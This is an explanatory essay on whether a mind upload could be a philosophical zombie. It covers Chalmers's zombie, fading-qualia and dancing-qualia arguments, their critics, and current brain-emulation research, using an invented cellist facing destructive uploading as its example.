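# Philosophical zombies and mind uploading: could a computational copy keep a person's values without conscious experience?

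## Uploads, zombies and two kinds of duplicate

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Engineers would record how the brain is built and how its parts interact, then run a computer system, called an upload, that processes information as that brain did. Nobody has yet made an upload from a human brain. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that an upload would have any experiences, even if it spoke, remembered and chose exactly as the person had. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that is outwardly like a person but has no experiences. If an upload could be a zombie, it is unclear whether it would still have the person's values, whether anything could be good or bad for it, and whether the person would have survived.

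In this debate, experience means phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to smell coffee or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat. The felt qualities of experiences are called qualia. Experience in this sense differs from intelligence and from the ability to talk about oneself, and no existing instrument detects it. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) observes that from a system's complete physical structure we might learn everything about how it behaves and functions, and therefore whether it is alive and intelligent, but still not know what its experiences are like or whether it has any.

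Chalmers describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to single neurons, learn to reproduce what each one does, and take over from them one at a time until a computer does all the processing. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that could capture the workings of individual synapses (the contacts between neurons) in a living brain without harming it, and Chalmers did not expect such technology soon.

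### What an upload would have to copy

A perfect upload would be a functional duplicate of the person, meaning that its parts would have the same causal relations to one another, to inputs and to outputs as the original's parts, whatever they are made of. Chalmers imagines a system with a computational element for every neuron, with exactly the same input and output behaviour, and further elements for any other brain components that matter. Artificial eyes, ears and limbs connect the system to a physical or virtual world. He assumes that such a system is possible, but if some part of a neuron's behaviour is not computable, no program will reproduce that part.

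Imitating a person's behaviour is a much weaker achievement. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, the language model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would draw on the stored memory or report that it had none.

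The difference can be hard to see from outside. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's 302-neuron nervous system to the simulated body of a fruit fly, and trained artificial networks between the two until the fly walked. The walking looked right, although nothing inside the system worked as a fly's brain does. One of the preprint's reviewers objected that worms also move rhythmically, so the training may have exploited a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. Another asked for a control with shuffled connections. Even so, the experiment shows why convincing behavior is poor evidence of a functional duplicate.

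By late 2026 researchers had complete wiring diagrams only for small animals. The largest, published by a consortium in September, covers the 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that such a map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not the exact strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems joined an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, and its chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly. In response, Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation,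 called for agreed standards of validation. But according to the company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the neurons are simplified, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly brain signals steer the body. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". The human brain is much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece mapped at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre, and that people had fully checked only 104 of its some 16,000 neurons. They add that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain simultaneously at single-cell resolution. A contributor to the same research, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects the first human brain to run on a computer within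 a few decades, though not in the next few years.

These gaps matter to the philosophy as well as the timetable. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an unresolved empirical question which biological details an emulation needs. Their candidates include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), signalling chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond, and individual proteins. A system that copied the neurons but left out a necessary detail would not be a functional duplicate, and its makers might not know. The philosophical arguments start from the assumption that the copying has succeeded and concern whether the copy would have conscious experience.

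Mara, an invented case, is a cellist with a terminal illness, living at a time when uploading works. A company offers her a destructive upload. Its technicians will preserve and scan her brain, which will end her biological life, and then start a system built from the scan and give it an artificial body. Three of her values matter here: she cares for her brother, who depends on her; she loves hearing Bach; and she wants to avoid pain, having had a lot of it from her illness.

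A person's values are the things that matter to her and the lasting dispositions through which they guide what she notices, chooses, gives up and regrets. A functional duplicate of Mara would have the same dispositions. It would ring her brother every evening, put on the cello suites and pull its hand away from a hot stove. The definition leaves open whether it would care about anything as it did so. Her brother needs food and company, and a carer with no inner life could provide both. But hearing Bach, in the sense that matters to Mara, is itself an experience, and so is being in pain.

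### The zombie argument

The British philosopher Robert Kirk recounts in *Zapping the Zombies* that zombies in Caribbean folklore are corpses that magicians make walk about and work. These would look and behave very differently from living people, but philosophical zombies would not. A physical zombie, or p-zombie, is an imagined being physically identical to a conscious person, down to the last particle, but without experience, so there is nothing it is like to be one. Mara's p-zombie twin has neurons, an illness and a bow arm identical to hers, and it plays as she does.

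Philosophers invented the zombie to test physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the facts, including those about experience. In two 1974 papers, Kirk argued that physicalists must accept what he called the Entailment Thesis, which says that the purely physical truths about the world entail the mental truths by logical or conceptual necessity. If zombies are possible, the entailment fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry borrows an illustration from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God has created the whole physical universe. A physicalist has to say that God needed to do nothing more to provide for consciousness. Anyone who disagrees thinks that God could have stopped there and left a world of zombies.

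Chalmers made the most systematic case in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). With the conclusion about physicalism spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Physical zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. So physical zombies are possible.
4. If physical zombies are possible, the physical facts do not by themselves fix the facts about experience, and physicalism is false.

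Let P be the complete physical description of our world and Q the claim that somebody in it is conscious. Physicalists hold that, necessarily, if P then Q. In a zombie world, P is true and Q is false, so if even one such world is possible, physicalism is false.

The argument needs a strict sense of "conceivable". In a loose sense, people can conceive of pain without nerve fibres, because they can master the concept of pain without having the concept of a nerve fibre. But in the same loose sense they can conceive that pi is a fraction of two whole numbers, which is impossible. Philosophers therefore usually count a claim as conceivable only if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone, however well they reasoned. A stricter standard makes the second premise easier to accept but the first harder.

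"Possible" here includes what could happen under different laws of nature. Chalmers does not think that zombies might exist in our world. Dualists, who hold that experience is something over and above the physical, can agree with physicalists that under our laws a working brain like Mara's always comes with experience. They add that these laws could have been different, as the strength of gravity perhaps could have been. A physicalist who wants to resist the zombie argument has to show that zombies are impossible in worlds with other laws too.

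Chalmers supports the first premise with more than his sense that the description contains no contradiction. One of his arguments adapts an example from Ned Block. Suppose that a crowd of tiny people disable your brain and do its work themselves, each using a phone to send and receive the signals of a single neuron. Chalmers needs us to admit only that it is an open question whether the whole arrangement would be conscious. If the question is open, we can conceive of the crowd running your body with no experience present, and he sees no reason why replacing the tiny people with neurons should make the lack of experience any less conceivable. The crowd is a functional duplicate made of unusual materials, so the argument starts from doubt about functional duplicates and extends it to physical ones.

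### Two physicalist replies

Daniel Dennett rejected the first premise. He wrote that people who claim to conceive of zombies "invariably underestimate the task of conception". They picture something that behaves normally, subtract a vague inner glow, and think they have imagined the whole case. For Dennett, consciousness is an enormous collection of informational capacities, such as noticing, comparing, remembering, anticipating and reporting. Mara's twin has all of them by definition, so he held that once we imagine them in detail, the twin lacks nothing. His critics reply that he has changed the subject, because these capacities are the part of consciousness that nobody finds puzzling. They also say that he assumes his conclusion by assuming that nothing else needs explaining.

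Kirk came to agree with Dennett about this premise, but for a different reason. The *Review of 'Zombies and Consciousness' by Robert Kirk* (2007) describes a book in which he rejects his earlier view and argues that the zombie story contains an unnoticed contradiction. We attend to our experiences, compare them and remember them, and these are cognitive activities in which one change causes another. In a zombie world the physical processes already do all the causing, so any experience added to it would have no effects and could take no part in these activities. The body would do all the attending and comparing, and Kirk can find nothing in the story that would put a person in touch with the added experience. Yet the story requires people to be in touch with their experiences, because that is what zombies are supposed to lack.

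Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny the second premise. They compare experiences to water. Nobody could work out by reasoning alone that water is H2O; chemists had to discover it. But given that water is H2O, there is no possible world in which water is something else. These physicalists hold that experiences are likewise identical with certain physical states, and that the identity is necessary even though only science could reveal it. They argue that zombies seem possible because we have two unconnected ways of thinking about one thing. We recognize a pain by having it and pick out a brain state through a theory, and reflecting on the two concepts will not show that they apply to the same state.

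Chalmers answers that zombies are harder to explain away than water without H2O. When we seem to imagine water without H2O, we are imagining a possible world where some other clear liquid fills the rivers, and misdescribing it. It is harder to redescribe a zombie that way, since whatever feels like pain is pain. He thinks his opponents have one reply left, that physics describes only the structure of matter, meaning how things are disposed to affect one another, and that the hidden intrinsic nature of matter supplies experience. A being with our structure but a different hidden nature could then be a zombie without being our full physical duplicate. Chalmers calls this view Russellian monism, and many physicalists like it no better than dualism.

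Opponents have also turned the form of Chalmers's argument against him. Keith Frankish developed the idea of an anti-zombie, a duplicate of one of us that is conscious purely because of the physical facts. Anti-zombies seem conceivable, so by the second premise they are possible. But then the same physical facts would make a zombie conscious too, so zombies are impossible. Either the step from conceivability to possibility fails, or zombies and anti-zombies are not both conceivable. Chalmers denies that anti-zombies are conceivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the arguments on both sides have become more sophisticated but not more persuasive, which seems a fair assessment.

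If Dennett is right, Mara's upload would have every capacity that makes up consciousness, and so would be conscious. The physicalists who compare pain with water instead identify experience with physical states. If those turn out to be states of living nerve tissue, a computer may not have them, and her upload may not be conscious.

### Why a zombie would say that it is conscious

Suppose Mara and her p-zombie twin each hear a Bach sarabande and say, "I felt that in my chest." In Mara, sound waves move the eardrums, signals cross the brain, and muscles shape the words. The same events happen in the twin, in the same order and from the same causes. The twin will also insist that it is conscious, write poems about grief and, if it has studied philosophy, argue that zombies are conceivable. G. F. Stout pointed out this consequence in 1931, and found it incredible on its face that human bodies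 would still have argued about materialism if nobody had ever felt anything.

Chalmers calls this difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgment. If physical causes fully explain why the twin claims to be conscious, the same causes fully explain why Mara does. Her experience then appears to contribute nothing to her saying that she has experiences, or even to the thinking that leads her to say it. She does have experiences and seems to know it, yet her claim appears to be true only by luck.

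Astral Codex Ten's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* summarises how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, used the difficulty to argue against p-zombies. Chalmers holds that a being who knew the position of every particle would still need to learn, as an additional fact, that humans have qualia. Yudkowsky replies that such a being would notice that humans discuss their qualia at length and that their internal narratives represent the same thing. Creatures without qualia, he argues, would be extraordinarily unlikely to behave like that. The being could therefore infer from the physical facts that humans almost certainly have qualia, and Yudkowsky concludes that qualia are not something additional to the physical.

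The blog post itself disputes the claim about likelihood. It considers creatures with human abilities and no experience, without assuming that they talk about experience. If one of them is shown a rose and asked how it knows that the rose is red, it cannot describe its photoreceptors, because it knows no more biology than most people do. It cannot answer that its mouth simply moved, because it can tell a deliberate act from a spasm. It will have to mention some visual information that reached the part of it that talks. That information cannot consist of a few words, since the creature can draw the rose in detail. It also cannot be a table of numerical colour codes, because humans take in a whole scene in a tenth of a second and could not read such a table that fast. So the creature will report that each point in view simply strikes it as having a certain colour, immediately and with nothing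 more to be said, which is close to what people say about the redness of red.

If this is right, the coincidence Yudkowsky points to is less improbable, because any system built to see and report as we do would end up talking about something like qualia. But this does little to help Chalmers, because the same reasoning explains our talk about experience without appealing to experience, and it leaves unexplained why the talk matches the facts. It may most help illusionists, who hold that qualia as philosophers describe them do not exist and that only our conviction that we have them needs explaining.

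Chalmers answers that we know our experiences by acquaintance. Having an experience puts a person in direct touch with it, whereas we know about tables by being affected by them. Acquaintance makes Mara's thoughts be about her experience and justifies her belief that she has it, even if the experience plays no part in causing the belief. Her twin forms the same apparent judgment from the same causes, but has no experience to be acquainted with and so no justification. This may show that Mara knows she has the experience, but it does little to explain the coincidence, since she would have said the same words without the experience. Chalmers can still hold that experience has effects in the actual world. It might act on matter, or it might be the hidden nature of the matter that produces the effects. The first option conflicts with the evidence that physical events have sufficient physical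 causes, and the second is obscure.

### The functional zombie

Mara's prospective upload raises a different worry. It would be a machine, physically quite unlike her, and it might be a functional zombie, meaning a functional duplicate of a person that is made of something else and lacks experience. Such an upload is a zombie upload. It too would say "I am conscious", so one might expect Yudkowsky's argument against p-zombies to work just as well against it.

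It works less well, because the upload has a history. Suppose that Mara is conscious and that her experiences cause her to talk about them. Over her lifetime, those experiences have given her brain its words for them, its memories and its habits of attention. The technicians copy the resulting organisation. If their machine runs without experience, it will still say that the sarabande was moving. This is no coincidence, because the full explanation of the remark leads back through the scan to Mara, who was moved by sarabandes. Similarly, a photocopied witness statement describes a robbery because somebody saw it, even though the photocopier didn't. The remarks of p-zombies can't be explained this way, because nobody in their world has ever had an experience.

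A functional zombie also does not imply that experience has no effects. When a surgeon replaces a heart valve with a mechanical one and blood flows as before, nobody concludes that the original valve did nothing. Similarly, experience could be a physical process in Mara's brain that produces her reports, while a different process, without experience, does the same job in the machine. Someone who believes in functional zombies can therefore be an ordinary physicalist about Mara and say that she knows about her experiences through their effects on her.

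The parallel between woman and machine still has some force. Each new remark the upload makes about music Mara never heard will have a complete explanation in its circuits, which will match step for step the one her neurons would have provided. Someone who thinks experience is whatever plays this part in producing reports will conclude that the upload has it, but someone who thinks experience is only one of several things that could play the part will not. They disagree about what experience is, and pointing out how improbable the reports would be without experience doesn't resolve that.

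People judging whether the upload is conscious therefore cannot settle the question from its testimony. Let C be the hypothesis that the upload is conscious and R its statement that it is. Mara would have made that statement, and a functional duplicate of her says what she would have said, so the probability of R is 1 whether or not C is true. By Bayes's rule, hearing R leaves the probability of C unchanged. What the upload says may still be evidence about the quality of the copying. If it denied having any experiences, which Mara never would, the technicians should suspect a fault in the scan.

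### Why the zombie argument does not settle the question

If the zombie argument fails and physicalism is true, anything physically identical to Mara is conscious. Her upload shares her functional organisation but is not physically identical to her, so concluding that it is conscious requires the further premise that functional organisation is enough for consciousness. Many physicalists accept that premise. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, many others allow that a merely functional duplicate might lack qualia, which is why an opponent of physicalism needs zombies that are physical duplicates.

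If the zombie argument succeeds, some possible world contains Mara's body without her experiences, and in our world some law of nature connects the two. The argument doesn't establish what that law connects experience to, which might be living tissue or functional organisation in any material. Chalmers, the argument's best-known defender, holds that it is organisation and that uploads would be conscious. This is consistent with the zombie argument because his view of uploads concerns our world, while the argument concerns worlds with other laws. He concedes that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but replies that we have no idea how a lump of neurons could be either. Without a principled difference between them, he would not deny consciousness to silicon while granting it to neurons. He also argues for his view by imagining that a brain's neurons are replaced one at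 a time.

Views on the two kinds of zombie therefore combine freely:

| View | Could there be a physical zombie? | Could there be a functional zombie in our world? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes, in a world with other laws | Very probably not |
| Dennett and other functionalist physicalists | No; for Dennett, the idea is incoherent | No |
| Physicalists who identify experience with particular states of the brain | No, though we can conceive of one | Yes, if the duplicate lacks those states |
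| Dualists who think that the laws tie experience to living tissue | Yes, in a world with other laws | Yes |

The third combination is common in current debates about machines. Proponents of biological theories of consciousness allow functional zombies, as do proponents of integrated information theory, which ties experience to the causal structure of the hardware. Few in either group allow p-zombies.

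So if the company told Mara that a zombie copy of her is impossible because the mind is physical, its answer would at best be true of an atom-for-atom replica, which nobody has offered to build. A sceptic who told her that her upload would be a zombie because zombies are conceivable would be no more justified. The zombie argument and its critics leave open whether her copy would have experience. That depends on whether, in our world, anything with the brain's functional organisation also has experience.

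## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron: the main argument that an upload would be conscious

The best-known argument that functional organisation is enough for experience is based on a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a brain's neurons one at a time. Chalmers (1995) used it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* to defend a principle he calls organizational invariance, which states that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences.

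Chalmers defines a functional organisation by its components, the possible states of each component, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on those states. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and Chalmers expects a description of individual neurons to be enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, because Mara asleep has the same wiring as Mara awake but not the same experiences.

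### Dave, Robot and Joe

Suppose a man called Dave is watching a basketball game. The players' red and yellow uniforms look bright to him, the crowd is loud and his head is throbbing. Robot, a functional duplicate of Dave with silicon chips in place of neurons, receives the same inputs and makes the same remarks. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that Robot has no experience, and tries to show that this assumption leads to an unbelievable conclusion.

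He imagines a series of systems between the two. The first differs from Dave by one neuron, which a chip has replaced. Tiny devices convert the electrical and chemical signals arriving at the chip into digital form, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other devices turn the result back into signals that the neighbouring neurons can use. In the next system, chips replace two adjacent neurons and communicate with each other digitally, with no chemistry between them. The chips spread until no neurons are left. If glial cells do relevant work, chips replace them as well. Every system in the series has the same functional organisation, so every one of them cheers and complains exactly when Dave does. The argument then runs:

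1. Robot has no experience (the assumption under test).
2. If so, then somewhere between Dave and Robot experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
3. It does not stop suddenly.
4. It does not fade away.
5. So the assumption is false, and Robot has experience.

If experience stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take Dave from vivid experience to none. Surgeons could swap the neuron and its chip back and forth, and his whole field of experience would vanish and return each time. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law contains a jump of this kind, and that any particular stopping point, such as 50 or 25 per cent replacement, would be arbitrary. He notes that some physical systems do change dramatically after a tiny push, but they still pass through the values in between. In his later paper on uploading, Chalmers adds that surgeons could replace the crucial component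 in ten smaller stages. Experience would then either fade over those stages or stop at one of them. If it stopped at one, surgeons could divide that stage again, and eventually a minute change would have to make the difference between full consciousness and none.

If experience faded along the series, Joe, who is about halfway through it, might see a washed-out pink where Dave sees bright red. He would hear the crowd as a distant rumble and feel his headache as the mildest twinge. But he has Dave's functional organisation, so he would still admire the vivid uniforms, grumble about the noise and ask for an aspirin. If what someone believes depends only on how their brain functions, he would sincerely believe everything he said. Joe would therefore be conscious, rational and free of any disorder in his thinking, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.

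Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Experience does fade in everyday life, for example when somebody falls asleep, but then the person's functioning changes too. Drowsy people who can barely see a scene do not calmly describe it in full colour. He argues that in every familiar case, conscious beings who are attentive and thinking clearly can judge their own experiences reasonably accurately. It is more plausible that experience never faded in Joe or in any other system in the series, including Robot.

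The philosopher John Searle imagined the halfway case differently, with a patient who notices that he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. This patient has true beliefs about his experience but has lost control of his body. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could hold the new beliefs. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did. The patient's thoughts would have to change from "nice game" to "I am trapped" without any change in how his brain works, as if they no longer depended on it.

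Chalmers presents this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof. He also denies that it is a version of the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap being a heap, so a single grain must still be a heap. That puzzle leaves out borderline cases, whereas Chalmers allows that experience might diminish by degrees and rejects the intermediate cases because of what they would imply about Joe.

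The conclusion applies to Mara even if nobody replaces her neurons one by one. Her technicians would scan her brain and start a finished system, but if that system has her functional organisation, it has the same organisation that gradual replacement would have produced. The argument needs another step, because the company is offering her a program on a computer, not chips in a skull. To cover this case, Chalmers imagines tiny people in place of the chips. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work. Chalmers holds that the organisation survives in the changing records and that the experience survives with it, although the experience belongs to the whole system and not to the worker. A processor that updates a stored list of neuron states does the same job as that worker. This step is more controversial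 than replacing neurons with chips, because parts that used to act on one another directly now do so only through a single worker.

### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where Dave sees red. The fading argument doesn't rule this out, because the systems in between could see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. Chalmers therefore offers a second argument. If Dave and Robot see such different colours, then somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but whose experiences differ noticeably, since ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue. Suppose Dave is one of the pair. Surgeons build the silicon circuit that the other system has in place of some of his neurons, install it in his head as a backup, and add a switch that passes control between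 the circuit and those neurons.

When they flip the switch, Dave's experience of the apple on his desk should change from red to blue. If they flip it repeatedly, the colour should dance between red and blue. But his functional organisation is the same in both positions, so he shows no surprise and forms no belief that anything has changed. Chalmers considers it absurd that somebody could attend closely to such a change and miss it. He adds that if this were possible, it might be happening to all of us, since the molecules that carry out our brain functions change constantly. The argument has small gaps. For example, it permits differences too slight to notice, and it can't compare two systems that run at very different speeds unless one is first slowed down.

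In 1995 Chalmers called the dancing qualia argument the more powerful one. It also counts against a loss of experience, since the switch could take Dave from vivid experience to tepid experience and back. Chalmers found it even harder to accept that someone could miss such a sudden and striking change than that Joe could be wrong. Mogensen reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that Chalmers has since reversed this ranking. One reason to think the dancing qualia argument weaker is that Dave must compare what he sees with what he remembers seeing to notice a change, and a failure in that comparison is easier to accept than Joe's errors about what he is feeling at the moment.

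### Whether Joe could be wrong

The fading argument depends heavily on the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe's thinking. Some people are badly mistaken about their experience, such as patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients are not fully rational, and that they invent explanations in a way Joe does not. He claims only that a rational being with unimpaired mental processes couldn't be so mistaken.

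Mogensen reports an objection from Ned Block's *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) to the word "unimpaired". The processes that should inform Joe about his experience are giving him false results, and it is natural to call that an impairment. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as Dave's because they have the same functional organisation. Block accuses him of assuming his conclusion, because the dispute is about whether functional organisation is all that matters. Whether an instrument is working properly depends partly on what it is supposed to measure. If a mechanic connects a car's fuel gauge to a full spare tank, every part of the gauge works as before, but it no longer shows how much fuel is in the main tank.

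The best reply is that Joe would still be a very strange case. Mogensen finds Block's complaint understandable, but says that something intuitively bizarre is happening to Joe and would not be surprised if somebody repaired the argument. People with Anton syndrome have brain damage, and careful questioning reveals odd reasoning. Joe's reasoning would seem normal however long anybody questioned him, which makes his errors surprising but not impossible. All our evidence that people know their own experiences comes from people whose brains have both the normal organisation and the normal biological material, so we cannot tell from it whether their self-knowledge depends on the organisation alone.

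### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed performing this thought experiment on a real volunteer, in what she calls the chip test. Technicians temporarily suppress a small region of the volunteer's brain and let a chip take over its function while the volunteer examines her own experience. They stop if she reports that some of it is gone, and continue to the next region if nothing seems to be missing. Schneider would trust the report of someone with only one small part replaced, but not a fully silicon person's claim to be conscious, because silicon might be the wrong material. She thinks a complete series of such checks would show that the chips support consciousness.

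Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test cannot reassure the people who want it. They imagine, as a simplification, that the brain has an introspection module that queries other regions and uses the answers to judge what the person is experiencing. Suppose that a chip takes over a region that normally produces the feeling of thirst. A good chip sends the signals that the region would have sent, including its answer to the query, so the volunteer concludes, after careful reflection, that she still feels thirsty. She would conclude this whether or not the chip supported any feeling of thirst.

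Philosophers disagree about whether introspection can be wrong, but Udell and Schwitzgebel find a problem for the test either way. If it can, anyone who doubts the finished machine's reports has the same reason to doubt the volunteer's. If it can't, because a real act of introspection contains the experience it is about, a sceptic has to ask whether the volunteer is introspecting or going through some other process that produces the same words. The test is therefore unnecessary for people who already think silicon could be conscious, and the sceptics who need it should not believe its results.

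As noted earlier, Mara's upload is certain to say that it is conscious, so its saying so proves nothing. Replacing her brain gradually would only produce more such statements. The test still has some use, because real chips may be imperfect. If Mara said during the procedure that the music had gone flat, her technicians would learn that a chip had changed how her brain worked. Udell and Schwitzgebel similarly suggest using the test to check whether the replacement has preserved the brain's internal organisation at an intermediate level of detail.

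Chalmers expected the reports to be favourable, but he drew a stronger conclusion from them. In 1995 he wrote that the subject of the switching experiment would report a constant red and that the evidence would be "hard to seriously dispute". In his paper on uploading, he predicted that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally, few will seriously think that those friends and relatives lack consciousness. He is probably right about what people will believe, but they would believe it even if all those friends and relatives had lost most of their experience.

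The fading argument can survive this criticism because it does not use Joe's reports as evidence. It relies on the claim that a conscious and rational being would not be so wrong. But its opponents already accept that Robot's processing can produce false claims to be conscious, and most of Joe's processing is now like Robot's. Chalmers answers that in Robot's case there is nobody to be mistaken, whereas Joe is a conscious subject. This difference is real and explains why Joe's case seems so much odder, but it doesn't explain how being a little conscious would enable Joe to detect what he had lost, since his organisation does not allow him to detect anything new.

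### The possibility that there is no fact about Joe's experience

Mogensen tries to avoid the argument's conclusion without claiming that Joe is wrong about anything. He starts with vague words like "heap" and "bald", which have borderline cases where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. On many accounts of vagueness, this is not due to our ignorance. He then supposes that some biological theory of consciousness is correct, so that Dave's experience of the game just is a certain pattern of activity across his brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain.

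He compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one speck at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anybody else. Joe is like the half-gold statue. It is indeterminate whether he has Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience, so it is indeterminate whether he has any experience at all.

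If this is right, neither of Chalmers's alternatives occurs. The experience does not fade, because nobody in the series sees pink uniforms, and it does not stop suddenly, because there is no adjacent pair in which it is true that one has the experience and the other lacks it. Chalmers's principle about self-knowledge also survives, because it applies to conscious beings, and it is not true that Joe is conscious. Joe may wrongly say that he is definitely conscious, but his mistake does not conflict with any known regularity, because nobody has ever observed how beings on the borderline of consciousness judge their own condition.

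Some logicians think that vague words have exact boundaries that we can never discover. On their view, one neuron does make the difference between a brain and something else, and experience does stop suddenly. Mogensen thinks a biological theorist can accept even this. Suppose somebody repeatedly writes a sentence describing a pair of socks as bright yellow, pressing more lightly each time. The writing becomes fainter, but the socks it describes remain bright yellow until there is no longer a sentence on the page. In the same way, the physical basis of Joe's experience might deteriorate until too little was left to present any scene, but the scene would stay as vivid as before until that point, so he would have no faded colours to overlook.

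The reply also needs an assumption about how the brain produces experience, because the surgeons may choose the order of replacement. Suppose they replace all the neurons that carry visual information before any others. A biological theorist would presumably say that Joe now hears the game but cannot see it. Joe would still insist that he could see, so he would be badly wrong about his experience after all. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of a brain-wide pattern produce experience only by belonging to the combined pattern, which is either brain activity, not brain activity, or a borderline case. On this assumption, Joe does not lose his sight first, because whatever happens to his visual experience happens to the rest of his experience at the same time.

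Mogensen calls this assumption neural holism. He derives it from the more general view that each part of a person's experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole, and from the claim that experiences are patterns of brain activity. Chalmers accepts the general view, with some caveats. Others reject it, often because they accept a theory like the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, on which activity in small areas at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But a person may be unable to report such local activity, so on Lamme's theory healthy people might often have experiences that they miss when they introspect. That would undermine the fading argument in another way, because Joe's errors would be less remarkable.

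Chalmers's best answer is that experience has no borderline cases. A dim experience is still an experience, and it is hard to conceive of a state between there being something it is like to be Joe and there being nothing. Once we know how many grains are in a pile and how they are arranged, there seems to be nothing more to find out about whether it is a heap, but we could know the position of every neuron and chip in Joe's head and still wonder whether he has a headache. Mogensen replies that philosophers have offered few explicit arguments against borderline experience, and that a sharp boundary is hard to believe in because consciousness evolved by small steps from single-celled life. He also says that assuming a sharp boundary is nearly the same as assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague.

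The last point is fair, and it limits what the fading argument can achieve. Mogensen has shown that someone who already believes a biological theory can describe the whole series without saying anything as strange as Chalmers claimed they must, if they also accept borderline experience and holism. He has not shown that Robot lacks experience, or given any reason to prefer neurons to silicon. Chalmers's argument may still persuade people who had no settled view.

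In a related proposal from 2006, Nick Bostrom suggested that Joe's experience is exactly like Dave's in quality but that there is less of it, roughly as there is less pain in the world when fewer people have the same headache. Joe would then be right about what his experience is like. Mogensen objects that the proposal leaves open what happens to Robot. If reducing the quantity never changes the quality, Robot has experience too, and Chalmers's conclusion follows. If the experience instead keeps its full quality until the last neuron is replaced, it stops suddenly. That last step would take Joe from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing, even if the quantity of experience left by then was very small.

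### Whether the replacement parts are possible

The argument assumes that a chip could do what a neuron does. Mogensen cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao for the hypothesis that nothing made of other materials could functionally duplicate a conscious brain. According to Udell and Schwitzgebel, Schneider also thinks that silicon chips will not match brains at the smallest functional scales, although they might at larger ones. A neuron's metabolism and its responses to many chemicals at once affect neighbouring cells, and a device that reproduced all of these effects might have to be another neuron.

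Chalmers has a good answer, because his principle is conditional: if a system has the same organisation as a brain, it has the same experiences. If no silicon system can have that organisation, the principle remains true but doesn't apply to any silicon system. He also argues that it should not matter if the intermediate systems were impossible for a merely technical reason, such as a lack of space for the chips. This is important for uploading because the intermediate systems are in one way harder to build than a finished upload. A chip in a living brain has to release real chemicals onto real cells, whereas an upload only has to calculate what the chemicals would have done.

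The answer is less useful to Mara. If silicon could not reproduce her brain's organization, organizational invariance could be true and still give her no reason to expect her upload to be conscious. She needs both the principle, which is a philosophical claim, and evidence that the company's machine reproduces that organization, which depends on unfinished neuroscience.

### Uploads that only behave like the original

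Even if exact duplicates are possible, the company may not sell them. Simulating every neuron would be expensive, and engineers might find that a much smaller program gave the same responses in all their tests. An upload compressed or optimised in this way has different components interacting by different rules, so it is not a functional duplicate and organizational invariance does not apply to it. Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that an upload might behave like the original while relying heavily on feed-forward processing, in which signals pass through once without looping back, and that outsiders might find this hard to detect.

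The fading argument does not extend easily to compressed uploads. It keeps Joe's beliefs constant while his experience supposedly fades, and his beliefs stay constant only because his functional organisation does. If engineers compress his brain a little at a time, that organisation changes at every step. Joe might then lose his beliefs and his experience together, even while he continued to say the same things. In that case he would not be mistaken about his experience, just as a person falling asleep is not.

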